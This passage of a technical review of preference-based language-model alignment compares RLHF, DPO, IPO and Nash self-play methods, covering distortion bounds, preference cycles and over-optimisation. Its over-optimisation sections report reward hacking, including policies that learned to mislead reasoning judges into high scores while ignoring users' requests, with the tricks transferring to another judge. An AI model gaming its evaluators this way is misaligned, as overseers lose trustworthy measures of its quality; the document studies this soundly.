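The proof for the Nash policy first compares it with the policy that has the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half of these comparisons, because no allowed policy beats it more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues then convert this win rate into utilities. The S-shaped curve σ is steepest at zero, so the same difference in utility can change the win rate more in some comparisons than in others. The conversion therefore loses up to a factor of D, which is the slope of the curve at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and k. The proof for a reward model compares both its chosen answer and the best answer with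 the sampled answers, so it makes the conversion twice and the factor becomes D².

No method can beat D in general, because very different levels of utility can produce the same comparisons. Suppose k = 4.6, 19% of users value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, and the other 81% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. A has 2.3 times the average utility of any other answer, but every pair of answers splits the population almost exactly 50-50, so the comparisons cannot reveal which answer is A. If there are many answers, a method will almost certainly fail to pick A. When users each judge several pairs, a method that uses patterns in one person's choices might find A, but the Nash policy and reward training don't use that information.

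The exponential result for reward models relies on the same weakness as the colour example. Most of the comparisons involve a third answer that the reference policy almost never gives, so the trained policy can't move to it. The reward model fits those comparisons well but puts the other two answers in the wrong order. If developers choose pairs in a correlated way instead of drawing each answer independently, the distortion has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues apply the same warning to Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes, because it pairs new and highly ranked models more often than others.

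Some of these bad cases may be rare. The exponential one arises only when people compare answers very different from those the reference policy writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward training can be when the reference policy supplies the answers, which is closer to common practice. Their theory also treats each prompt separately, gives everyone the same k and assumes that people's utilities can be added together. The Nash policy's guarantee still holds for training with a KL penalty, relative to the best policy that stays at least as close to the reference.

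### What the minority gets

When there is a Condorcet winner, the Nash policy without a KL penalty always gives that answer and never the ones a minority prefers. Like reward training, which always gives red, it gives only one colour, in this case blue. The table shows 31% for red because the KL penalty keeps the policy near a reference that gives all three colours. At β = 0.01, the Nash policy gives blue more than 99.9% of the time.

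A policy could instead pick a random voter and give that person's favourite, so it would answer blue 60% of the time and red 40%. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that a language model already does something like this before preference training, with each writer's influence depending on how much text they contributed.

Shi and colleagues examine whether a game could reproduce the population's proportions. When preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the target policy π* gives each answer with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the answer's score. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other, π* gives the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. Shi and colleagues prove that for any smooth payoff based on pairwise preferences, there are cases where π* is not the game's only equilibrium.

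In the proof, the payoff between two different answers can be any smooth function f of the ratio of their target probabilities, since comparisons reveal only this ratio under Bradley–Terry. An answer's payoff against itself is a constant, c. Neither f nor c may depend on the number of answers, n.

1. If π* is the only equilibrium, it must earn the same average payoff against every answer.
2. This must remain true for every possible target, including after a small shift of probability from one answer to another. The only functions that allow this have the form f(z) = a + b log z + d/z.
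3. Putting this form back into the condition in step 1 gives b = 0 and c = a − d(n − 1).
4. Since c can't depend on n, d must also be 0. Every payoff is then the same constant, so every policy is an equilibrium and π* isn't the only one.

A solution exists if the payoff is allowed to depend on n. But for a language model, n is the number of possible answers, which is enormous and unknown.

The theorem covers games without a KL penalty, and adding one can change the conclusion. If Bradley–Terry holds, the reference policy gives every answer equally often and β is 1, reward training produces exactly the target policy. This is why DPO turned a 60% preference into a 60% probability in the earlier comparison with IPO. A game with log-odds as its payoff and the same penalty would also produce the target policy. Real reference policies are far from uniform, so setting β to 1 isn't enough to get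 proportional answers. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work that gets proportional answers by modifying the RLHF objective.

### Giving different people different answers

If the model knew which group each user belonged to, it could give everyone their favourite, with red for the red voters and blue for the blue voters. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that chatbots with user accounts often have relevant information, such as custom instructions and memories of past conversations. They also note that the Nash policy's guarantee covers the whole population and may not hold for a particular group within it.

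If groups don't overlap, a developer could solve one game per group. If they do, a user can belong to several groups but receives only one answer, and solving a game for every combination of groups would leave too little data for each. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm learns one policy that takes all of a user's groups into account. With enough comparisons, its distortion for each group is at most D, measured against the best single policy for that group. The number of comparisons it needs grows slowly with the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

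They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and other ratings to measure utility. In the worst-off group, the average distortion was 1.28 for the Nash policy and 1.08 for theirs. Both figures are far below the worst-case bounds, which suggests that ordinary disagreements may reduce utility much less than the theory allows. But choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among open-ended responses. The method also requires developers to name the groups in advance, and it can't help if the information developers have about users doesn't help predict those users' preferences.

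When developers don't know the groups, a reward model can at least show where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that return a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. They used a dataset in which some labelers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, without telling the model which labelers had done which. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels.

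One of the new models did slightly worse than the ordinary one, at 32%, when the researchers used its average score. The figure fell to 13% when they used the low end of each answer's range of scores. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary reward model. Using the low end penalises answers that some labelers would score very badly, so it works like a veto for strong objections. That suits harmful requests, but on questions of taste it would favour the bland compromises that critics fault Borda for.

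## Are real preferences cyclic often enough to matter?

The case for training towards a Nash equilibrium is strongest when preferences among good answers are cyclic. Cycles can appear in one person's choices, in the majority votes of people whose individual preferences are consistent, or in the verdicts of model judges, and each kind has different implications for training.

A single person can choose in a cycle, for example when they weigh two criteria and ignore small differences on one of them. The usual reference is a 1969 paper by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Suppose a reader picks the more accurate of two answers, but picks the shorter one if their accuracy differs by 5 percentage points or less. Three answers are 90%, 85% and 80% accurate, with lengths of 300, 200 and 100 words. The 100-word answer beats the 200-word one, which beats the 300-word one. But the 300-word answer beats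 the 100-word one, because a gap of 10 points is too large to ignore.

Majorities can cycle even when no individual does, as in the earlier example of three people with rotated rankings. Condorcet formalised this paradox in 1785, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces it to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. Kenneth May extended it in 1954 to people whose choices vary at random. Model judges can also produce cycles, but these may be mistakes that no group of people shares.

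### A theorem that makes cycles almost certain

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025, accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*), Liu, Long and colleagues require only that a reward model give the majority's choice in each pair the higher score. They prove that, when there are no ties, such a reward model exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

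They then calculate how often cycles arise when each labeler ranks n answers at random according to the Luce model. Every answer has a weight. A labeler draws the top answer with probability proportional to its weight, then draws the next from those that remain, and so on. With at least three labelers and weights within fixed bounds,

P(some cycle exists) ≥ 1 − c₁ e^(−c₂ n)

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of labelers and the bounds, but not on n.

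A simple case shows why the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of answers grows. If three labelers rank at random with equal weights, any three answers have a 5.6% chance of forming a cycle. If 300 answers are split into 100 separate groups of three, the chance that no group forms a cycle is 0.944^100, or about 0.3%.

But these cycles come from asking only a few people. In the Luce model, a labeler ranks answer i above answer j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λ is an answer's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ as the score, so the population that supplies the labelers has no cycles, and a reward model could represent its preferences perfectly. If three answers have weights of 2.25, 1.5 and 1, the majority preferences of three labelers form a cycle 4.2% of the time. With 101 labelers, the figure is below 0.1%. If the set of answers is fixed and all the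 weights differ, the probability of a cycle approaches zero as the number of labelers grows. Liu and colleagues keep the number of labelers fixed and leave open what happens when labelers and answers both increase.

The theorem therefore matters most to a developer who wants to satisfy those particular labelers. If they are a sample of a much larger group of users, the developer should want to average out random variation in the sample, as fitting a reward model does. Real populations may also contain lasting disagreements that the Luce model leaves out, and these could cause cycles that remain however many people vote. The theorem does not establish how common such cycles are.

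### Cycles below the best answer

Even a real cycle may not affect which answer is best. Liu and colleagues give an example in which 51% of people prefer the first answer to the second, 51% prefer the second to the third, and 54% prefer the third to the first. A fourth answer beats them all, with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, so without a KL penalty the Nash policy always gives the fourth answer.

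How often a Condorcet winner exists is therefore more informative than how often a cycle does. For m labelers drawn from the Luce model, Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of a winner shrinks like

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

apart from logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. This is 1/√n for three labelers and 1/n for any even number. If three labelers rank at random with equal weights, a winner exists about 94% of the time with 3 answers, 68% with 10, 26% with 100 and 9% with 1,000.

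The caveat about small panels applies here too, because in the full population the answer with the largest weight is always the Condorcet winner. Because the weights are bounded, adding more answers also keeps producing close rivals to the best one. Samples from a language model contain many close rivals, but often because they are paraphrases, and a cycle among paraphrases does no harm. Cycles also matter less when the majorities are small. If every majority in a cycle is 51%, a policy that always gives one answer from the cycle still wins 49% of comparisons with its strongest rival.

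### Cycles in the verdicts of model judges

Two studies report how often judges contradict themselves when comparing three answers to the same prompt. Tripathi and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public dataset with several answers to each prompt, and varied the order in which the judge saw the answers. They counted every case in which A beat B and B beat C but A did not beat C, so their count may include ties between A and C. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to questions in *LFQA-HP-1M*. They tested three judges on a sample, running each comparison three times and taking the majority verdict.

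Mistakes alone could explain rates like these. Suppose a judge has a perfectly consistent ranking but departs from it on a share e of pairs, independently each time. Three answers form a cycle if only the comparison of best with worst goes wrong, or if only the other two do. The total probability is e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e), which simplifies to e(1 − e). The last column gives the value of e that would produce each observed rate without any true cycle:

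| Judge | Study | Intransitive verdicts | Error rate that would explain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Tripathi and colleagues | 10.8% | 12% |
| Llama-3-70B | Tripathi and colleagues | 7.6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | Jahan and colleagues | 4.7% | 5% |
| Llama-4 | Jahan and colleagues | 12.2% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Jahan and colleagues | 15.3% | 19% |

These error rates are all plausible for a judge comparing similar answers. Tossing a coin for each pair among three answers would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

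Position bias can also create cycles. A judge that sees the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A and always picks the first answer produces a cycle every time. Jahan and colleagues list the pairs in this order when they define a cycle, and describe no correction for position in that test. In a separate test, swapping the two answers changed accuracy by 0.5 percentage points for GPT-4o, 1.7 for Llama-4 and 2.0 for Gemini 2.5. The three models rank in the same order by cycle rate, but three judges are too few to establish a link. Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order would not remove position bias.

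### Several orderings inside one model

Chawla and colleagues went further in separating noise from structure. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: the populations of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes, the funniness of jokes, and whom a runaway car should hit in the Moral Machine dilemmas. The models judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders, with four versions of the prompt and random letters as labels.

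Chawla and colleagues tested for a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Any model with one score per item and independent noise meets this condition. They fitted a single ordering to each set of verdicts and simulated 1,000 datasets from it. In nearly every case, the real data had more violations than noise would produce. The excess remained when they held the prompt and the order fixed. On average, A's win rate over C fell short by between 0.02 and 9 percentage points more than noise would explain, depending on the model and task.

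Many of these violations are not cycles. If A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C only 70% of the time, the condition fails but A is still the clear winner. But some are cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

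Chawla and colleagues propose that such a model mixes several internally consistent orderings, much as an electorate does. A statistical model with up to five orderings usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as one with a single ordering, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. They have not confirmed the orderings by looking inside the models, and correlated errors could produce similar results.

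On factual tasks, the extra orderings are confusions. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ordering placed Denver 41st in size among the 50 cities, but two other orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, placed it third. A pairwise preference model trained on these verdicts would learn the confusion, and training a Nash policy on that model would treat it as a real preference. Representing cycles helps only when the people the judge stands in for have cyclic preferences themselves.

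Human votes on the Moral Machine dilemmas also split into three orderings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favors saving children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favors saving doctors and executives. This is good evidence of lasting disagreement, but not of a cycle. If the votes in the largest group always followed its ordering, they would decide the majority on every pair, so the majorities could not cycle.

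### Why human data say so little

Most collections of human preferences could not show a cycle among answers even if one existed. In Chatbot Arena, users typically compare two answers to a prompt of their own, so there is no third answer to complete a cycle. When one labeler ranks several answers, as in InstructGPT, the pairs taken from that ranking cannot form a cycle. Neither can preferences inferred from each answer's vote score, as in the Reddit and Stack Exchange data that makes up much of LFQA-HP-1M.

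Votes like those in Chatbot Arena can still test Bradley–Terry for whole models, by comparing the actual win rate between two models with the rate their ratings predict. Reflection AI's prediction of Beam's win rate against GLM-5.2 was a test of this kind. It was derived from Bradley–Terry ratings fitted to an automated judge's comparisons with six anchor models on 455 prompts. The prediction was accurate, which is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of models, and cycles on individual prompts can cancel out when results are averaged.

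Beam's single quality factor, which correlated at 0.95 with overall preference, is more direct evidence against cycles. But the study was poorly suited to finding them, because it compared answers only with an anchor, which cannot complete a cycle, and kept only the judgements that agreed most closely, which discarded much of the disagreement that produces majority cycles. A correlation of 0.95 also leaves about 10% of the variation in preferences unexplained. That remainder hardly matters when one answer is much better than another, but it could decide between the similar, high-quality answers that a policy writes late in training.

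Preference models that can represent cycles offer another indirect test. Huang and colleagues' hybrid model did only slightly better than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench 2, which suggests that cycles were not both common and strong there. But RewardBench 2 tests whether a model can pick the best answer, so it is unlikely to reveal cycles.

### Where to look, and how

Cycles should be rare where answers have a correct order, as in math, code and factual questions, and any that appear there are probably the judge's mistakes. They should also be rare when answers differ in only one respect, such as length. People may disagree about the ideal length, but majority preferences cannot cycle if each person likes an answer less the further it is from their own ideal. The economist Duncan Black proved the general result in 1948.

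Majority cycles are most likely in tasks where several qualities conflict and no group with a shared ranking makes up a majority, such as political and moral questions, creative writing and personal advice. Even in these tasks, if each person's preferences are consistent, a cycle requires disagreement, but disagreement alone is not enough. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, only about 6% of the ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three answers produced a cycle.

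A decisive study would need perhaps 200 prompts from both kinds of task and six clearly different answers to each, all from a well-trained policy. Fifty people would judge each prompt's 15 pairs of answers, in random order. These 150,000 judgements, about a ninth of the number in LFQA-HP-1M, would reliably detect cycles whose majorities are well above 65%. Detecting majorities of 55% would take at least 400 people per pair. Some people should judge all 15 pairs and repeat a few, so that the researchers can distinguish majority cycles from careless choices and cycles in one person's preferences. Six answers contain 20 groups of three, so some cycles would appear by chance. The researchers should therefore compare their count with simulations from the best-fitting single ordering, as Chawla and colleagues did.

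The most useful measurement would be the win rate of the safest single answer to each prompt against its strongest rival. If that answer wins 49% of the time, a policy that mixes answers can raise the worst-case win rate by only one percentage point. If it wins only 33%, as in a cycle where each answer beats the next 67% of the time, mixing can raise the worst-case win rate by 17 points, and the choice between a reward model and a Nash policy matters.

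## How does each approach fail when it is optimised hard?

A policy learns human preferences from an imperfect proxy, such as a reward model, a fixed set of comparisons or a judge. Early in training, the proxy's errors matter little because the answers it favours are usually better. Later, the policy increasingly gives answers that the proxy overrates, and their real quality levels off or falls. All three approaches are prone to this problem, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

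### Measuring the damage without people

Tracking real quality throughout training would take a very large number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people:

1. The gold model scored pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair became the chosen one. This gave 100,000 comparisons.
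2. The researchers trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons.
3. They optimised against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N selection.
4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves that fitted the gold score were

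best-of-N: d(α − γd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − γ log d)

Here α measures the initial gain and γ measures how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. The best-of-N curve returns to zero at twice the distance at which it peaks, and the reinforcement-learning curve does so at 2.7 times its peak distance. Beyond that point, the gold model scores the answers below those of the initial policy.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller γ. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference.

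Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score, but it never falls. For it to fall, the proxy must be less accurate on the unusual answers that training leads to, which is Gao and colleagues' main explanation.

Their curves did not establish how far a developer should optimise with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

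√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. According to their bounds, ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 1.2 to 2.3. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, it explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, but plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. They also selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

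Their theory includes a case where hard optimisation does no harm. If the proxy gives each answer its expected gold score given the data, any gain in the proxy's score brings an equal gain in the gold score on average. Further optimisation eventually stops helping, but the gold score doesn't fall. The harm comes from proxies that overrate answers for which there is little data.

### DPO and IPO over-optimise too

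DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β and the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. SLiC stops widening the gap between two answers once the gap is large enough. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

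As the policies moved further from the reference, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak KL constraints, most policies peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO generally stayed closer to the reference than DPO at the same β, and with 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimisation. At least for summaries, this supports Azar and colleagues' argument that IPO's bounded target restrains the policy better.

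The cause probably differs from that in RLHF, because offline DPO doesn't score new answers during training. Training can instead shift probability to answers outside the dataset, as in likelihood displacement. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on one artificial preference pair, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

The usual training statistics give little warning. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy tracked the win rate. A fall in the preferred answers' likelihood was also an unreliable sign, because win rates at first improved as it fell. Developers therefore need to evaluate answers from several checkpoints, including early ones.

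### Length as a shortcut

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a model trained on comparisons can learn to favour length itself. Gao and colleagues mention that policies in other experiments wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better. *Lecture 9*, which accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, lists typical signs of over-optimisation, including long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful.

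All three approaches can favour longer answers if the comparisons do. Suppose that in the data, the longer of two answers wins 60% of the time, however large the difference in length. A reward model will give longer answers higher scores, and DPO will learn the same pattern as an implicit reward. In the preference game, the longest possible answer beats every other answer, so without a KL penalty the Nash policy always gives it.

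Win rates limit the incentive to write longer answers, whereas a reward model's score could keep rising with length. In this example, every win rate lies between 40% and 60%, so at β = 0.1 the game can multiply the odds of a long answer against a short one by at most exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4.

Correcting for length doesn't prevent over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, win rates still rose and then fell, and the correction may have made over-optimisation worse. They also found that length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in those held closer to the reference model. They hypothesise that a model relies more on simple features when it has little capacity or can't move far from the reference.

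The choice of penalty can also affect answer length. *RSPO* (2025) added several penalties to the self-play method SPPO. The usual KL penalty improved performance, but strengthening it made answers longer. A forward KL penalty averages over the reference policy's answers instead of the trained policy's. It shortened answers, but strengthening it also lowered the win rate. For one model, *RSPO* combined the two penalties.

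### Does optimising preferences directly avoid the problem?

Munos and colleagues suggest that optimising preferences directly, instead of a learned score, could avoid reward hacking. One argument for this is that a pairwise model's probabilities, unlike a reward model's scores, barely depend on which answers labelers happened to compare. But as Xu and colleagues note, the data determine those probabilities only for the kinds of pairs they cover. For unfamiliar answers, a pairwise model has to extrapolate, as a reward model does.

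An equilibrium of a mistaken preference model is also mistaken. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, and prefer either of them to a misleading answer, C, 90% of the time. The preference model is right about A and B but predicts that C beats each of them 55% of the time. The reference policy gives C 1% of the time and divides the rest equally between A and B. The regularised equilibrium is then:

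| β | A | B | C | How often people prefer the policy to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% | 12% | 2% | 57% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 2% | 5% | 58% |
| 0.02 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 26% | 0% | 74% | 23% |

Quality rises and then falls as the penalty weakens, just as it does with a reward model. The error about C is large, but if the penalty is weak enough, any prediction above 50% would have the same effect.

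Self-play may steer training towards the judge's mistakes, because it reinforces whatever the judge prefers, right or wrong. Once most answers use the same trick to fool the judge, the trick no longer gives them an advantage over each other, but an honest answer without it would lose to them, so training does not remove it. Developers would not see a suspicious rise in reward, because the average win rate in self-play is always 50%.

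There is some evidence of this in practice. In *RSPO*, the length-adjusted win rate of ordinary SPPO began to fall in the third round, which the paper attributes to over-optimisation. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) also says general preference models are still vulnerable to reward hacking, citing a 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues. Few studies, if any, seem to have run a controlled test like Gao and colleagues', with a gold standard, on an algorithm designed to reach the Nash equilibrium.

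### When the gold standard is fooled

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the closest available test of pairwise self-play. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its judgements, some by answering immediately and others by reasoning first. They then used these judges to train three policies with GRPO.

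Most of the experiments used judges that scored one answer at a time, from 0 to 9. With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually received the top score from their own judge, while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the collapse, but did not prevent it. Giving the largest judge a rubric that the gold judge had written for each prompt did not prevent it either.

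Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters received very high scores from the gold judge. Their scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But when the researchers read 100 outputs from one of these policies, they found it had learned to mislead the judge instead of doing what users asked. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this behaviour, but the judge still gave the outputs high scores.

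A judge's accuracy on existing answers did not predict which kind of failure would follow. The largest non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 out of 100 for agreement with the gold standard, slightly higher than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's 85.9. Reasoning judges trained without examples of the gold judge's reasoning scored 85.1 and 86.0, and led to the same collapse as the non-reasoning judges.

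Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with pairwise judges, rewarding each answer by its win rate against the policy's other answers, which is an approximate form of self-play. Again, training with a non-reasoning judge led to severe reward hacking, while training with a reasoning judge produced policies that earned high gold scores through misleading outputs.

These outputs also worked on a judge that played no part in training. On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark that compares answers in pairs, GPT-4.1 was the judge. The two Llama policies, each with 8 billion parameters, scored as follows:

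| Judge used in training | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, one answer at a time | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Reasoning, pairwise | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| OpenAI's o3, for comparison | 92.4% | 86.8% |

Pairwise training may have taught the policy tricks that work on a pairwise benchmark. But the two judges also differed in size, and there was only one policy of each kind.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be able to manipulate a reward model, and warned that their curves might no longer hold for models that could. This happened here. The gold score kept rising, so anyone looking only at the curve would have concluded that training had succeeded.

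### Which defences fit which approach?

Developers can apply most defences to any of the approaches, but not equally easily:

| Defence | RLHF with a reward model | DPO and IPO | Pairwise judges and Nash methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Easy to add, but often no better than stopping early | Part of the method, and more effective in IPO | Part of Nash-MD and INPO, but missing from SPPO |
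| Ensembles and pessimism | Suitable, if scores are comparable across models | Mainly useful for labelling pairs | Suitable, because probabilities are already comparable |
| Fresh human labels | Retrain the reward model | Collect new pairs from the current policy | Retrain the preference model or judge |
| Stronger judge | Score new answers, or relabel the training data | Label the pairs once | Judge throughout training, at a high cost |

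The KL penalty helps in some settings but not in others. When Gao and colleagues varied its weight in PPO training, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty did no more than stopping early would have done. Liu and colleagues tried four weights with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the policies hacked the judge at every weight. In *RSPO*, the usual KL penalty did reduce SPPO's late decline, perhaps because nothing else in SPPO keeps the policy close to the original model throughout training. For direct methods, *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces a variant of DPO that controls the penalty differently, and the variant's best performance was higher than DPO's.

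An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately on similar data. Suppose three of them score an ordinary answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and a strange one 0, 1 and 5. The averages are equal, but a developer who uses the lowest score will favour the ordinary answer. This is a form of pessimism, which means lowering an answer's score when its quality is uncertain. Aouad and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a policy trained on ordinary fitted scores can fail while one trained on pessimistic scores succeeds, provided the data cover the right answers. But pessimism also penalises good answers that are merely unusual.

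Reward models can also seem to disagree because their scores contain arbitrary constants, but subtracting each model's average score for a group of answers to the same prompt would remove these constants. Pairwise models don't have this problem, and Xu and colleagues' method also separates two kinds of uncertainty. A prediction of 50% may mean that people are evenly divided, in which case a better judge will not help much, or that the pair is unlike anything in the training data, in which case a better judge is worth asking.

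Ensembles cannot correct a mistake that all their members share, such as a preference for length. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, state in their study's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* describes Adv-RM, which trains a generator to find answers that one reward model rates highly and another does not. These answers can reveal weaknesses before the policy exploits them, but only where the two models disagree.

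A stronger judge is safest in offline DPO, where it labels the data only once. In self-play or GRPO, the policy can exploit the judge throughout training, as the policies trained by Liu and colleagues did. Evaluating with a different judge is sensible but not enough, since the same exploits worked on GPT-4.1.

Fresh human labels are the only one of these defences that adds new information about what people want. Gao and colleagues did not test them, but used their formula to estimate the benefit. If developers retrain the reward model at k evenly spaced points along the way, the gold score at distance d rises by

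γ d log k

Taken literally, this means that four rounds of labels would quadruple the highest achievable gain, which is implausible. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short. They also point out that labelers sometimes choose answers that only appear to do what they want, and new labels would reward misleading answers just as the old labels did.

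## Which approach produces the better model in direct comparisons?

Reinforcement learning on answers generated during training has usually beaten DPO on a fixed dataset, though sometimes by only a point or two. Several methods designed to reach a Nash equilibrium have beaten iterative DPO by larger margins. Most of that lead remains when a scalar reward model supplies the preferences, so that part can't come from handling cyclic preferences. The experiments differ too much in tuning, training data and judges to support an overall ranking.

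### Reinforcement learning against DPO

Two studies from 2024 compared DPO with PPO, using models of the Llama 2 generation. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* found PPO ahead in every test, from dialogue to competitive programming. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* separated the effects of the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. It found that PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5 percentage points in math and 1.2 in general domains. Better preference data mattered more, raising scores for instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points.

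PPO's larger lead in math fits the earlier point that likelihood displacement is riskier when few answers are correct.

In theory, the two methods have the same optimal policy, given unlimited data and sufficiently flexible models. A reward model learns only from the recorded comparisons, so it can't add information about what people want, and neither can unlabeled answers from the policy. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) try to explain the performance gap by arguing that recognising a good answer is often simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn to do it from relatively few comparisons. On their account, reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, whereas DPO has to use the same comparisons to choose among all policies.

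Suppose labelers prefer summaries that name the person a post is about. A reward model can learn this rule from a modest number of examples, and reinforcement learning can then train the language model to follow it on new posts. DPO has to teach the model how to write such summaries from the original examples alone. If this explanation is right, PPO's advantage should shrink when a good answer is as easy to write as to recognise, as it may be for one-word replies.

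In the earlier experiment on routes through a graph, DPO learned to recognise correct routes but could not write one, which complicates this explanation.

### How much comes from fresh answers?

Unlike ordinary DPO, PPO uses a separate reward model and trains on new answers from the policy. Later work tried to separate the effects of these two differences. According to Tsai and colleagues, a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the data fully explained the advantage of online training, and pointed to sampling from the current policy as the deciding factor.

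The answers used for training don't have to come from the latest version of the model. Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) generated answers with a copy of the model that they synchronised with the one in training only every few updates. This worked about as well as fully online training and much better than offline methods. The result is encouraging for the use of iterative DPO, which generates answers in large batches.

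Tsai and colleagues report a less favourable result. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for three rounds on its own fresh answers, rated by GPT-4o, and it reached a win rate of 37.0% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0. Ordinary DPO on a fixed public dataset reached the same score, though the comparison isn't clean because the two runs used different data and amounts of training. The score rose well above 37% only when the training data included GPT-4o's own answers.

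### Nash-MD against a reward-trained policy

Munos and colleagues included a policy trained by standard RLHF in their summarisation experiment. A large language model, PaLM 2 Large, compared each pair of policies. The Nash policies differed in the weight of the reference policy, here the fine-tuned starting model, in the blend they trained against:

| Reference policy's weight in the opponent | Win rate against the RLHF policy | Win rate against the starting model |
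|---|---|---|
| 0% (self-play) | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 12.5% | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 25% | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 37.5% | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 62.5% | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 75% | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 100% (starting model only) | 14.8% | 94.3% |

The best blend won clearly, but it was the best of twelve Nash variants, including four that used moving averages of past policies. Only five of the twelve beat the RLHF policy, two of them by one point or less. The dip at 25% also suggests that chance differences between runs account for several points.

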